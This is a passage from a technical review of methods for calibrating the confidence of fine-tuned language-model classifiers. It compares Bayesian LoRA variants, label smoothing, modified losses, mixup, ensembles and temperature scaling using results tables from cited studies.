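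Their training sets were also large. On small ones, a model can become very overconfident even though LoRA keeps its pretrained weights frozen. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa with LoRA on RTE, a dataset of about 2,500 text pairs, and got an ECE of 20.9 points, almost the same as the 21.2 that Tomihari and Sato measured after full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trained for much longer (5,000 updates in batches of 32, or more than 60 passes over the data), so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

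### The weight penalty as a prior

Pretrained weight decay has a second interpretation, which leads to methods designed for small datasets. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before one sees the labels. Bayes' rule combines it with the data:

P(w | data) ∝ P(data | w) × P(w)

The result is called the posterior. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on the pretrained weights, with variance 1/λ for each weight. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

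−log P(w | data) = total log loss + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² + constant

The last two terms come from the prior, and the constant does not depend on w. Minimising the log loss plus the penalty is therefore the same as finding the most probable weights under this prior.

For example, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 100. Moving one weight by 0.2 then adds 100/2 × 0.04 = 2 to the loss. The log loss here is summed over all the labelled texts, so this penalty is spread over 500 texts in a small dataset and 50,000 in a large one. The same prior therefore keeps the model closer to its pretrained weights when there are few labels, as it should.

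*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) uses this prior and explains that the fine-tuning data has little effect on the model if the variance is very small, while the pretrained knowledge has no effect if the variance is very large.

Giving every weight the same variance is crude, since some weights can probably change more than others without harm. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) compared learned priors with non-learned ones on image classification. With 100 training images of flowers, the test error was 52.8% with the learned prior, 71.0% with the non-learned prior and 68.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 images, the errors were 8.5%, 10.7% and 9.6%. These results suggest that a good prior matters most when labels are scarce and that a poor one can do worse than ordinary fine-tuning, though they measure error rather than calibration.

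A fully Bayesian classifier averages the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights instead of using only the most probable one. Suppose three equally plausible settings put the probability of a class at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 for an unusual text. Their average is 0.78, so the classifier is less confident than it would be with the first setting alone. On a typical text, the three might give 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and averaging would change little.

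Averaging over every weight in a large language model is impractical, so most recent methods average only over the LoRA weights. If these are all zero, the model is the same as the pretrained one, so a prior centred on zero also keeps it close to its pretrained state.

### A Laplace approximation over the LoRA weights

The method that Yang and colleagues developed, Laplace-LoRA, starts from a model that has already been through ordinary LoRA fine-tuning:

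1. It measures how sharply the training loss curves around the fine-tuned weights. If the loss hardly changes when a weight moves, the data say little about that weight.
2. It approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the fine-tuned weights, which is wide in the flat directions and narrow in the steep ones.
3. For each new text, it works out how this uncertainty affects the logits, draws random logits accordingly, turns each draw into probabilities with softmax and averages them.

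With about 6 million LoRA weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, the full table of curvatures would have 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues use a compressed version for each layer. They can also choose the prior's variance from the training data, without holding back any labels.

After Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA on the small version of Winogrande, where the model decides which of two names fits a gap, it had an ECE of 31.2 points and a log loss of 3.15. Laplace-LoRA reduced these to 2.1 points and 0.60. Accuracy stayed at 67% because the method does not move the centre of the distribution.

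The same procedure produced smaller gains on RoBERTa, where the ECE fell from 20.9 to 12.4 on RTE and from 18.4 to 12.9 on WiC. Yang and colleagues then held back 20% of the training texts and used them to choose either the prior's variance or a temperature. The table gives the ECE for the smaller RoBERTa, with log loss in brackets.

| Dataset | LoRA | With temperature scaling | With Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
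| RTE | 17.8 (0.76) | 4.5 (0.54) | 2.7 (0.54) |
| MRPC | 10.2 (0.66) | 1.9 (0.32) | 2.2 (0.34) |
| WiC | 22.8 (1.00) | 5.8 (0.62) | 5.5 (0.62) |
| CoLA | 10.4 (0.50) | 2.9 (0.40) | 2.8 (0.39) |
| BoolQ | 9.2 (0.54) | 3.5 (0.49) | 1.9 (0.48) |

Scaling with a single temperature did almost as well as the Laplace approximation. The columns may not come from exactly the same runs, because the reported accuracy on RTE rises from 70.9% to 72.6% with temperature scaling, which can't change accuracy. But this barely affects the comparison between the last two columns, where the accuracies match.

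The Laplace approximation can also overcorrect. On Mistral 7B, it raised the ECE on the easier set of ARC science questions from 8.5 to 21.6 points. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, found a larger increase with Qwen3 8B on the same questions, from 2.8 to 35.1 points. The model was still right 96% of the time, so it must have been severely underconfident, with an average confidence of about 61%.

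Laplace-LoRA reduced miscalibration on unfamiliar questions but did not eliminate it. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenBookQA and tested it on law questions from MMLU. The model's ECE was 35.2 with ordinary LoRA and 24.7 with Laplace-LoRA, and its accuracy was 37% with both.

Yang and colleagues report that measuring the curvature adds about 10% to the training time and 1% to 5% to the memory. Samplawski and colleagues measured a different stage, prediction, and found that the method needs far more memory there than the others do, and that this memory use grows quickly with model size.

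### Learning the uncertainty during fine-tuning

Laplace-LoRA can describe the uncertainty around the fine-tuned weights but can't move them somewhere better. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, presented a method that learns both together. For each weight in A, it learns a mean and a standard deviation, while B remains an ordinary matrix. Each training step draws random values for A and minimises

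log loss + (1/2σ²)(‖M‖² + ‖Ω‖²) − Σ log Ω

where M contains the means, Ω the standard deviations, and σ is the standard deviation of the prior. The middle term pulls the means towards zero, and so the model towards its pretrained state. The last term becomes very large if a standard deviation approaches zero, which stops the training from settling on a single set of weights. At prediction time, the classifier averages over several random draws.

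Two successors from 2025 try to do this with fewer computing resources. ScalaBL places a random vector, with one number per unit of rank, between B and A, so it learns far fewer standard deviations. TFB needs no extra training. It adds as much noise to a finished LoRA model as it can without changing the log loss on a reference dataset by more than a small tolerance.

Samplawski and colleagues, some of whom developed ScalaBL, compared these methods on Qwen3 8B using four sizes of Winogrande. The table gives ECE, with log loss in brackets, both averaged over four seeds.

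| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 26.4 (3.03) | 22.7 (2.61) | 17.0 (1.42) | 5.3 (0.36) |
| Temperature scaling | 13.2 (0.64) | 12.6 (0.58) | 10.3 (0.52) | 5.8 (0.37) |
| Laplace | 17.7 (0.65) | 18.9 (0.61) | 9.9 (0.47) | 2.3 (0.34) |
| BLoB | 12.6 (0.72) | 10.8 (0.61) | 6.6 (0.44) | 3.5 (0.36) |
| ScalaBL | 15.2 (0.80) | 12.5 (0.65) | 4.1 (0.44) | 2.3 (0.39) |
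| TFB | 23.1 (2.06) | 19.9 (1.87) | 14.0 (0.99) | 4.1 (0.36) |

The methods differ most on the small datasets. With 160 examples, BLoB halved the ECE and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.9%. With 10,234 examples, ordinary LoRA was already fairly well calibrated, and its accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 85.0% for BLoB and 82.5% for ScalaBL.

None of the methods made the model reliable with 160 examples. BLoB and ScalaBL picked the right name almost three-quarters of the time, but their log loss was higher than 0.69, which is the loss from always giving each name a probability of 0.5.

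Dataset size is confounded with repetition here, as in several earlier experiments. Every model trained for 5,000 updates in batches of four, which is 125 passes over the smallest set and about two over the largest. Stopping earlier on the small sets might have removed much of the overconfidence without any drawback. Repetition may also explain why TFB had so little effect on the small sets. Samplawski and colleagues used the training set as TFB's reference and allowed the loss to change by only 0.3%, so TFB could add very little noise to a model with almost no training loss left.

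Temperature scaling had an unrealistic advantage because it used 30,164 additional labelled questions, and nobody with 160 labels has a validation set that large. But the table may also understate what temperature scaling can do. It made the log loss slightly worse at the largest size, even though a temperature of 1 would have left the probabilities unchanged, so either the validation questions differed from the test questions or the fitting was imperfect.

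A low ECE can also mean that the prior was too strong for the model to learn the task. With 640 examples and the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), BLoB had an ECE of 1.6 but an accuracy of 50.1%, no better than guessing. Ordinary LoRA reached an accuracy of 57.4%.

BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB need little extra memory, but each prediction in this comparison took ten passes through the model instead of one. Samplawski and colleagues think that collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature is probably simpler for someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier. They think the case for Bayesian methods is strongest when pretraining provides little information about the task and there are few labels.

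*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that takes less compute to train than running several models. It adds about 420,000 parameters and uses about 1.2 times as much training compute as ordinary LoRA. On models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, the paper reports reductions of up to 84% in ECE and up to 76% in log loss. These are the largest reductions relative to ordinary LoRA, which is often a weak baseline. On the small Winogrande set, for instance, Laplace-LoRA had already cut Llama 2's ECE by 93%, and temperature scaling cut its log loss by 75% when Yang and colleagues held back some labels.

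### Priors that favour uncertainty on unfamiliar text

A prior centred on the pretrained weights doesn't directly constrain the classifier's confidence. A new classification layer also has no pretrained weights to stay close to.

*Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025, describes a prior that gives more probability to weights that make the model uncertain about inputs clearly different from the training data. The paper reports significant improvements in calibration, selective prediction and detection of unfamiliar kinds of input, for both image and text classification.

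*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) applies the same idea to hospital patients and describes the parts of such a prior. The prior on the pretrained weights is a Gaussian centred on their pretrained values, as in pretrained weight decay. The prior on the final layer is a Gaussian centred on zero, and a final layer whose weights are all zero gives every class the same probability. A further term favours weights that leave the model uncertain about a set of context inputs, which the user chooses to be unlike the training data.

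For a text classifier, the context could be unlabelled texts from other sources. This resembles joint training on Wikipedia text, except that the prior directly encourages uncertain class predictions instead of relying on word prediction to preserve them.

A prior that lowers confidence on unfamiliar texts can lower it too far, because those texts are not always difficult. After training on Quora questions, RoBERTa classified 86% of the tweet pairs correctly. If a prior pushed its confidence on tweets down to 50%, its ECE would be about 36 points, compared with 10 points after full fine-tuning. Such a prior makes most sense for texts that fit none of the classes, where no confident answer could be right. For texts that the model can still classify, the user would need some labels to find out how uncertain the model should be.

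## Trials of changed losses, added data and averaged models

Restraining the weights limits confidence indirectly. A more direct method is to change the loss so that becoming almost certain does little to reduce it. Other methods blend or alter the labelled texts, or average the predictions of several models. Researchers first tested most of these ideas on images, usually with networks that had no pretraining.

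### Four changes to the loss

On a text that the model already classifies correctly, log loss keeps falling as the probability of the true class approaches 1. Label smoothing changes the target so that this no longer happens. With K classes, the targets are

tₖ = 1 − α for the true class, and α / (K − 1) for each other class

and the loss is −Σₖ tₖ log qₖ. With α = 0.1 and three classes, the targets are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal them, so going above 0.9 raises it.

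An entropy penalty keeps the ordinary target but adds a cost for concentrating the probabilities on one class:

L = −log q_y + β Σₖ qₖ log qₖ

Here q_y is the probability of the true class. The sum is the negative of the entropy, and the entropy is highest when all the classes are equally likely.

Brier loss is the Brier score, summed over the classes and used for training:

L = Σₖ (qₖ − yₖ)²

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It is still lowest at complete certainty, but the incentive fades sooner. For a correct two-class prediction at confidence 0.99, widening the margin lowers Brier loss about 25 times more slowly than log loss.

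Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

L = −(1 − q_y)^γ log q_y

With γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 when q_y is 0.5 and 0.001 when it is 0.9, so training concentrates on the texts for which the model still assigns the correct label a low probability.

The table shows which confidence minimises each loss for a two-class model that is equally confident in every answer.

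| Loss | Model right on every training text | Model right on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.88 |
| Brier loss | 1 | 0.90 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 1 | 0.65 |

Log loss and Brier loss are proper losses, so they are lowest when confidence equals accuracy, as the last column shows. The other three are lowest when confidence is below accuracy. The resulting underconfidence can offset the overconfidence that comes from fitting the training texts too closely, but the two errors may differ in size.

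### When label smoothing helps

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that smoothing improved the calibration of image classifiers and a translation model. Desai and Durrett tried it on BERT and RoBERTa with α = 0.1, and the results were mixed. The table gives ECE in points, averaged over five runs.

| | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
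| BERT, log loss | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.49 | 7.03 | 8.51 | 12.62 |
| BERT, smoothing | 7.12 | 6.33 | 10.01 | 3.74 | 6.30 | 5.73 |
| RoBERTa, log loss | 1.93 | 2.33 | 1.76 | 3.62 | 9.55 | 11.93 |
| RoBERTa, smoothing | 6.38 | 6.11 | 8.81 | 4.50 | 8.91 | 2.14 |

Smoothing raised the ECE on all three in-domain datasets and lowered it in five of the six out-of-domain cases. For RoBERTa trained on SWAG, the ECE rose from 1.76 to 8.81 in-domain but fell from 11.93 to 2.14 on HellaSWAG.

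Suppose smoothing lowered this model's confidence by about 10 points on both test sets. Confidence would go from 2 points too high to 8 points too low on SWAG, and from 12 points too high to 2 points too high on HellaSWAG. The measured ECEs are close to these figures. Because α is fixed before training, regardless of how overconfident the model would otherwise have been, smoothing can easily overcorrect a model that was nearly calibrated.

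In *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022), smoothing lowered the same models' accuracy on SWAG, from 79.4% to 74.9% for BERT and from 82.5% to 79.1% for RoBERTa. In other trials accuracy fell much less or not at all, so drops this large may be specific to these experiments.

Models fine-tuned on smaller datasets are often overconfident in-domain too, which smoothing can correct. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, fine-tuned BERT on six classification tasks with between 7,010 and 22,552 training texts. Smoothing cut the average ECE from 9.2 points to 4.7 and barely changed accuracy. They chose α on validation data, which helps avoid overcorrection.

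Label smoothing lowers confidence on both right and wrong answers. When Chen and colleagues used it for T5 on MNLI, the ECE fell from 8.35 to 3.41. Average confidence fell from 96.5% to 86.9% on right answers and from 84.1% to 76.7% on wrong ones, so confidence separated the two slightly less well. On ANLI, a harder dataset for the same task, T5 was right about 31% of the time but still 78% confident after smoothing.

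Smoothing has shown the same advantage on unfamiliar texts in other experiments. Dan and Roth found it effective out-of-domain across several sizes of BERT, while corrections made after training worked in-domain. Xiao and colleagues also found that BERT trained with smoothing had a lower ECE out-of-domain than in-domain, as expected if the model was underconfident on familiar texts.

### Smoothing in models that generate text

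Huang and colleagues applied smoothing during instruction tuning, where every token in the vocabulary is a class. They trained three base models on three instruction datasets and tested them on MMLU exam questions. The table gives the ECE without and with smoothing at a rate of 0.1.

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
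| Gemma 2 2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. The same smoothing rate reduced the ECE by 34 points in one case and by 2 in another. Subtracting a fixed amount from confidence can't explain that difference. Smoothing also limits how far training can push the logits apart, so it has a larger effect on a model that would otherwise have become very overconfident.

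After tuning on the same data, label smoothing clearly improved Llama 3's calibration at 8 billion parameters, but only weakly at 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the small models' large vocabulary relative to the size of their internal vectors. To reach a confidence of 0.99 with two classes, one logit has to exceed the other by 4.6, but with 256,000 tokens it has to exceed all the others by about 17. Small models have shorter vectors, which limits how large their logits can get, and smoothing doesn't help a model that can't become overconfident.

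The mathematics gives only a lower limit on the model's uncertainty, and Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit the explanation well. It has one of the largest vocabularies but was the most overconfident model without smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a function that caps its logits, but a cap should make high confidence harder to reach. The problem is unlikely to affect a text classifier with a new output layer, because that layer has only one output per class.

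Smoothing over a large vocabulary also takes a lot of memory, because the loss uses every logit. Huang and colleagues wrote custom code that reduced memory use for 8,192 tokens from 28 GB to 1.2 GB. Smoothing over only a few classes takes negligible extra memory.

### Mixed results for the other losses

The entropy penalty had little effect in one study and worked well in another, probably because they used different values of β. Kim and colleagues tuned their methods for accuracy and used β = 0.001. With a tenth of the training data, RoBERTa's ECE fell from 7.42 to 6.62 on SST-2 and by less than 0.2 on the other two datasets. With a penalty this small, a two-class model that classifies every training text correctly can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin until it reaches about 1,000, so the penalty sets no practical limit. Kong and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 and chose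 the one with the best validation ECE. On their six datasets, the penalty lowered the average ECE from 9.2 to 4.5, slightly more than smoothing did.

The evidence on Brier loss also conflicts. In the small-data experiments by Kim and colleagues, it reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 11.37 to 7.21 on 20 Newsgroups and from 4.08 to 2.69 on TREC, but only from 7.42 to 7.15 on SST-2. Accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. Adding the same tiny entropy penalty lowered ECE on SST-2 to 5.68. The penalty may matter more here because Brier loss barely falls when the predicted probability of the correct class rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

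Xiao and colleagues compared five losses on BERT and found that it was less well calibrated with Brier loss than with smoothing or focal loss. They trained on at least 25,000 texts for at most five epochs, with early stopping, while Kim and colleagues trained on at most 9,100 texts for ten epochs. A loss that slows the growth of confidence is more useful when a model trains for longer on fewer texts. This may explain why the results differ, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

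Xiao and colleagues recommend focal loss. They set γ to 5 when the predicted probability of the true class was below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise. Focal loss had a competitively low ECE on all three of their tasks, both in-domain and out-of-domain, whereas the other losses tended to do well in only one of those settings. Models trained with focal loss were also the best at giving unfamiliar texts lower confidence than familiar ones.

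That second result matters less than it seems, since unfamiliar texts are not always harder to classify. Focal loss also favours a confidence well below the true accuracy, so its low ECE must depend partly on how closely the model fits its training texts. Xiao and colleagues tested the losses only on the smaller BERT, so their recommendation may not hold for other encoders or for training sets with only a few hundred labels.

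### Blending pairs of examples

Mixup creates new training examples by blending pairs of existing ones:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

If a positive and a negative review are blended with a weight λ of 0.7 on the positive one, the target is 0.7 positive and 0.3 negative. Training uses random values of λ, so the model learns to change its confidence gradually between examples instead of being nearly certain everywhere.

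Researchers apply mixup to text by blending the vectors that represent two sentences, since the sentences themselves can't be averaged directly. *On Mixup Training* (2019) describes an early test on three text datasets, in which mixup clearly improved the calibration of a small network that started from pretrained word vectors.

Zhang and Vaidya (2021), in *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration*, tried MixUp at three places in BERT: the word vectors going into the model, the final vector for the whole text, and a layer chosen at random for each batch. They used either all the training texts or only 32. The table gives the average ECE over five runs.

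| | IMDb, 32 texts | IMDb, 25,000 | AG News, 32 texts | AG News, 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.0 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Blending text vectors | 21.0 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Blending word vectors | 8.9 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Blending at a random layer | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

With 32 film reviews from IMDb, blending at a random layer also raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. This is one of the largest improvements reported for a very small dataset, but the baseline was unusually bad: its average confidence was about 97%, while its accuracy was 68%. Zhang and Vaidya reported results from the epoch with the best accuracy, and choosing that epoch reliably requires far more than 32 labelled texts.

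Blending works less well when word order matters. On CoLA, which tests grammar, both methods that blend individual words lowered performance slightly. For RTE and BoolQ, Zhang and Vaidya blended only the text vectors. ECE fell from 27.6 to 20.8 and from 24.8 to 21.8, respectively, but the models remained badly overconfident.

On large datasets, Mixup can make calibration worse. When Park and Caragea trained RoBERTa on SNLI with blended word vectors, its ECE rose from 1.93 to 7.67 in-domain and from 3.62 to 16.85 on MNLI. The larger error on MNLI, which has harder texts, suggests overconfidence, the opposite of what blended labels should cause. Park and Caragea suspect that some blends conflict with real examples.

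Park and Caragea developed a version of mixup that selects which texts to blend. It sorts the training texts into easy and hard ones, using the average margin between the true class's logit and the highest other logit during training. It then blends each text with the most similar and the most dissimilar text from the other group. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 1.41 on MNLI and from 9.55 to 3.94 on TwitterPPDB. Park and Caragea tested the method only on the same very large datasets as Desai and Durrett, so its value with few labels is unknown.

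### Small steps towards and away from real texts

Kong and colleagues object that a straight blend may not resemble any real text. They use the term "data manifold" for the region that the vectors of real texts occupy. They train BERT on two kinds of artificial example, one inside this region and one outside it.

The on-manifold regulariser changes a training text's input vectors very slightly, in the direction that makes BERT's representation of the text more like that of another text. The training target for the changed text is 90% the first text's label and 10% the second's. This should make confidence change smoothly between real texts.

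To make the second kind of example, the method applies a change ten times larger to a training text, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Such a change tends to move the example away from real texts. The example has no label, and an entropy penalty pushes the model to spread its probability over all the classes. This off-manifold regulariser should lower confidence on unfamiliar texts.

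The six datasets come from news posts (20 Newsgroups), scientific articles (Web of Science) and questions (Yahoo). Kong and colleagues made two datasets from each source, one with all the classes and one with only some, leaving the rest to serve as unfamiliar text. The table gives the in-domain ECE, with the number of classes in brackets.

| Method | News (15) | News (20) | Science (100) | Science (134) | Yahoo (8) | Yahoo (10) |
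|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.2 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| Label smoothing | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Entropy penalty | 7.2 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 6.0 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Both regularisers | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The regularisers did best on five of the six, and accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning. However, they beat a well-tuned entropy penalty by only about 1 point on average, and they need roughly five passes through the model for each update instead of one.

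Most of the in-domain benefit came from the on-manifold part. Used alone, with its step size tuned separately, it had an ECE of 2.8 on the 15 news classes, better than the 3.7 for both parts together, and its accuracy was 1.3 points higher. The off-manifold part helped detect unfamiliar text. For BERT trained on the 20 news classes, the score for detecting film reviews by the model's low confidence was 21.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, 43.9 with the best on-manifold setting and 63.9 with both parts. The five held-out news classes were much harder to detect, and the score was only 9.7 even with both parts.

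### Altering the words

A simpler way to add data is to change a training example's words and keep its label. Easy data augmentation (EDA) replaces some words with synonyms and randomly inserts, swaps or deletes others. A related method only inserts punctuation marks.

In experiments by Kim and colleagues with a tenth of the training data, EDA lowered RoBERTa's ECE on SST-2 from 7.42 to 5.01, but BERT's only from 9.49 to 8.93. Inserting punctuation had little effect and sometimes made calibration worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that EDA and Mixup do better because they expose the model to more varied examples.

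For T5 on MNLI, Chen and colleagues found that EDA, which adds randomly edited copies of training examples, raised the ECE from 8.35 to 9.15. The copies still have a target probability of 1 for one class, so nothing in the loss discourages certainty. The random edits can also make the label wrong. Deleting "not" from a sentence may reverse what it implies, whereas most film reviews would keep their sentiment if they lost a word.

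### Averaging several predictions

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several models trained separately on the same data. Its confidence can't be higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower where they disagree. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than a single member, so averaging reduces overconfidence both by lowering confidence and by raising accuracy. If the members are already calibrated, though, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident.

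Dropout at test time approximates an ensemble with a single model. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training and is normally switched off for prediction. Leaving it on makes the probabilities differ slightly from pass to pass, and the classifier averages them over several passes.

Kim and colleagues found that ensembles gave a larger absolute reduction in ECE on the small version of all three datasets than on the full version, for both RoBERTa and BERT. With 10% of SST-2, an ensemble of RoBERTa models had an ECE of 4.88, compared with 7.42 for a single model. With all the data, the ensemble had an ECE of 3.10, compared with 4.13.

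Xiao and colleagues were less impressed by ensembles. They compared four ways of adjusting a model's uncertainty and ranked them by how much each reduced the ECE:

1. temperature scaling;
2. dropout at test time, with ten passes;
3. an ensemble of five models;
4. learning a distribution over the weights of the classification layer alone, which made calibration worse.

They suggest that ensembles help pretrained models less because all the members start from the same checkpoint and so make similar mistakes. This is plausible, but the members in the other study also shared a checkpoint and initially differed only in the new layer. The amount of data probably matters too. Kim and colleagues found that the members disagreed more often when trained on only 10% of the data. With many examples, the members learn nearly the same classifier, and averaging changes little.

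Dropout no longer beat ensembles in the small-data experiments. On the 10% version of SST-2, it reduced RoBERTa's ECE only to 6.84. Kim and colleagues used at most five passes and selected a dropout rate, no higher than 0.1, based on accuracy, so the predictions may have varied too little for averaging to help. Kong and colleagues used ten passes and cut BERT's average ECE from 9.2 to 6.1.

### Comparing the remedies on small datasets

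Kim and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for someone with few labels, having run all the methods below on the same 700 film reviews and 910 news posts. Accuracy is in percent and ECE in points, both for RoBERTa and averaged over five seeds. Times are relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and the times for averaging methods assume two members or passes.

| Method | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 ECE | News accuracy | News ECE | Training time | Prediction time |
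|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.2 | 7.42 | 76.6 | 11.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Label smoothing | 91.2 | 6.03 | 76.4 | 11.36 | about 1 | 1 |
| Brier loss and entropy penalty | 90.3 | 5.68 | 76.1 | 6.62 | about 1 | 1 |
| Mixup (text vectors) | 90.9 | 6.46 | 76.7 | 11.22 | about 1 | 1 |
| Dropout at test time | 91.0 | 6.84 | 76.6 | 10.18 | 1 | 2 |
| Partly shared ensemble | 91.3 | 6.21 | 76.3 | 5.61 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
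| Full ensemble | 91.4 | 4.88 | 78.1 | 7.51 | 2 | 2 |
| Brier loss, entropy penalty, Mixup and full ensemble | 91.8 | 2.36 | 78.1 | 2.00 | 2 | 2 |

The partly shared ensemble is a single network with separate copies of only its first and last attention layers. It needs only slightly more compute than one model and did well on the news posts.

Combining the methods gave by far the lowest ECE on both datasets without reducing accuracy, and BERT's results were similar (2.48 and 2.20). The combination can overcorrect a model that is already nearly calibrated. On TREC with all 4,900 training questions, it raised RoBERTa's ECE from 2.41 to 2.78, although with only 500 test questions this difference could be due to chance.

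Label smoothing has the broadest support. Four separate groups found that it lowers the ECE of overconfident models, although it did not help RoBERTa on the news posts above. Several studies also found that Mixup helps on small or medium-sized datasets, but the benefit varies a lot with where the blending happens. The evidence that ensembles help more when data are scarce comes from one study and covers two encoders and three datasets. Among these trials, only Xiao and colleagues tested focal loss, and only Kong and colleagues tested their two regularisers.

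The comparison on small datasets also leaves out stopping training earlier, which takes less compute. Kim and colleagues did not report results for the ordinary model stopped at its lowest validation log loss, so some of these methods may mainly be correcting the effects of training for too long.

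## Corrections made after fine-tuning

The remedies described so far change the training or average several models' predictions. Another option is to adjust the finished classifier's probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for modern networks, does this with a single number. It reduced ECE the most in Xiao and colleagues' ranking and needs no further training, but it requires labelled texts that the classifier has not trained on.

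### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them less even. The logits stay in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. For example, if one of two logits exceeds the other by 3, the confidence is 0.95. At a temperature of 1.5, the gap shrinks to 2 and the confidence falls to 0.88.

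To choose T, one calculates the logits for some held-out texts and finds the temperature that minimizes the average log loss on their labels. If a classifier has a gap of 3 between its two logits on every text and gets 88% of the texts right, the best temperature is about 1.5, because the loss is lowest where confidence equals accuracy. The search is fast because the model only has to process each text once. Desai and Durrett tried values in steps of 0.01.

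The temperature can't be chosen using the training texts. A classifier usually gets nearly all of them right, so the best temperature for them would be about 1 or lower, and the overconfidence on new texts would remain or get worse.

### Familiar and unfamiliar texts

Desai and Durrett fitted temperatures on in-domain development data and applied them to in-domain and out-of-domain texts. The table shows the ECE before and after scaling. It also gives the temperature that would have been best for each test set, but finding that temperature requires labels from the same source.

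| Tested on | BERT ECE | BERT best T | RoBERTa ECE | RoBERTa best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 → 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.93 → 0.84 | 1.16 |
| QQP | 2.71 → 0.97 | 1.34 | 2.33 → 0.88 | 1.39 |
| SWAG | 2.49 → 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.76 → 0.76 | 1.10 |
| MNLI | 7.03 → 3.61 | 1.41 | 3.62 → 1.46 | 1.25 |
| TwitterPPDB | 8.51 → 7.15 | 2.91 | 9.55 → 7.86 | 2.79 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 → 12.83 | 3.61 | 11.93 → 11.22 | 2.77 |

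Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's in-domain ECE to between 0.76 and 0.88, not much more than chance alone would produce on test sets of this size. ECE on HellaSWAG barely changed. RoBERTa's best temperature was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG, so no single temperature works well for both. With two classes and a logit gap of 3, a temperature of 1.10 gives a confidence of 0.94, while 2.77 gives 0.75. Temperature scaling worked better on MNLI because the best temperature there was close to the one for SNLI.

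BERT's best temperature on SWAG was 0.99, which hardly alters the probabilities, yet its ECE fell by two thirds. The temperatures may have varied a lot between the five runs, or the temperatures and ECE figures may come from different runs.

Temperature scaling also worsened the in-domain calibration of the label-smoothed models. RoBERTa's ECE on SNLI rose from 6.38 to 8.70, although a temperature fitted to the true labels should have corrected its underconfidence. Desai and Durrett may have fitted it to the smoothed targets instead. With those targets, a three-class model that is right 91.2% of the time has its lowest loss at 82.5% confidence, 8.7 points below its accuracy. When combining the two methods, it is better to fit the temperature to the original labels.

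A temperature fitted on in-domain data can also work on out-of-domain texts if they are no harder. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on DynaSent, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 9–17 points to 1–3, both in-domain and on the two easier sentiment datasets. Out-of-domain texts are more usually harder, and scaling left large errors on them. For T5 fine-tuned on MNLI, the ECE on ANLI fell only from 54.3 to 44.2.

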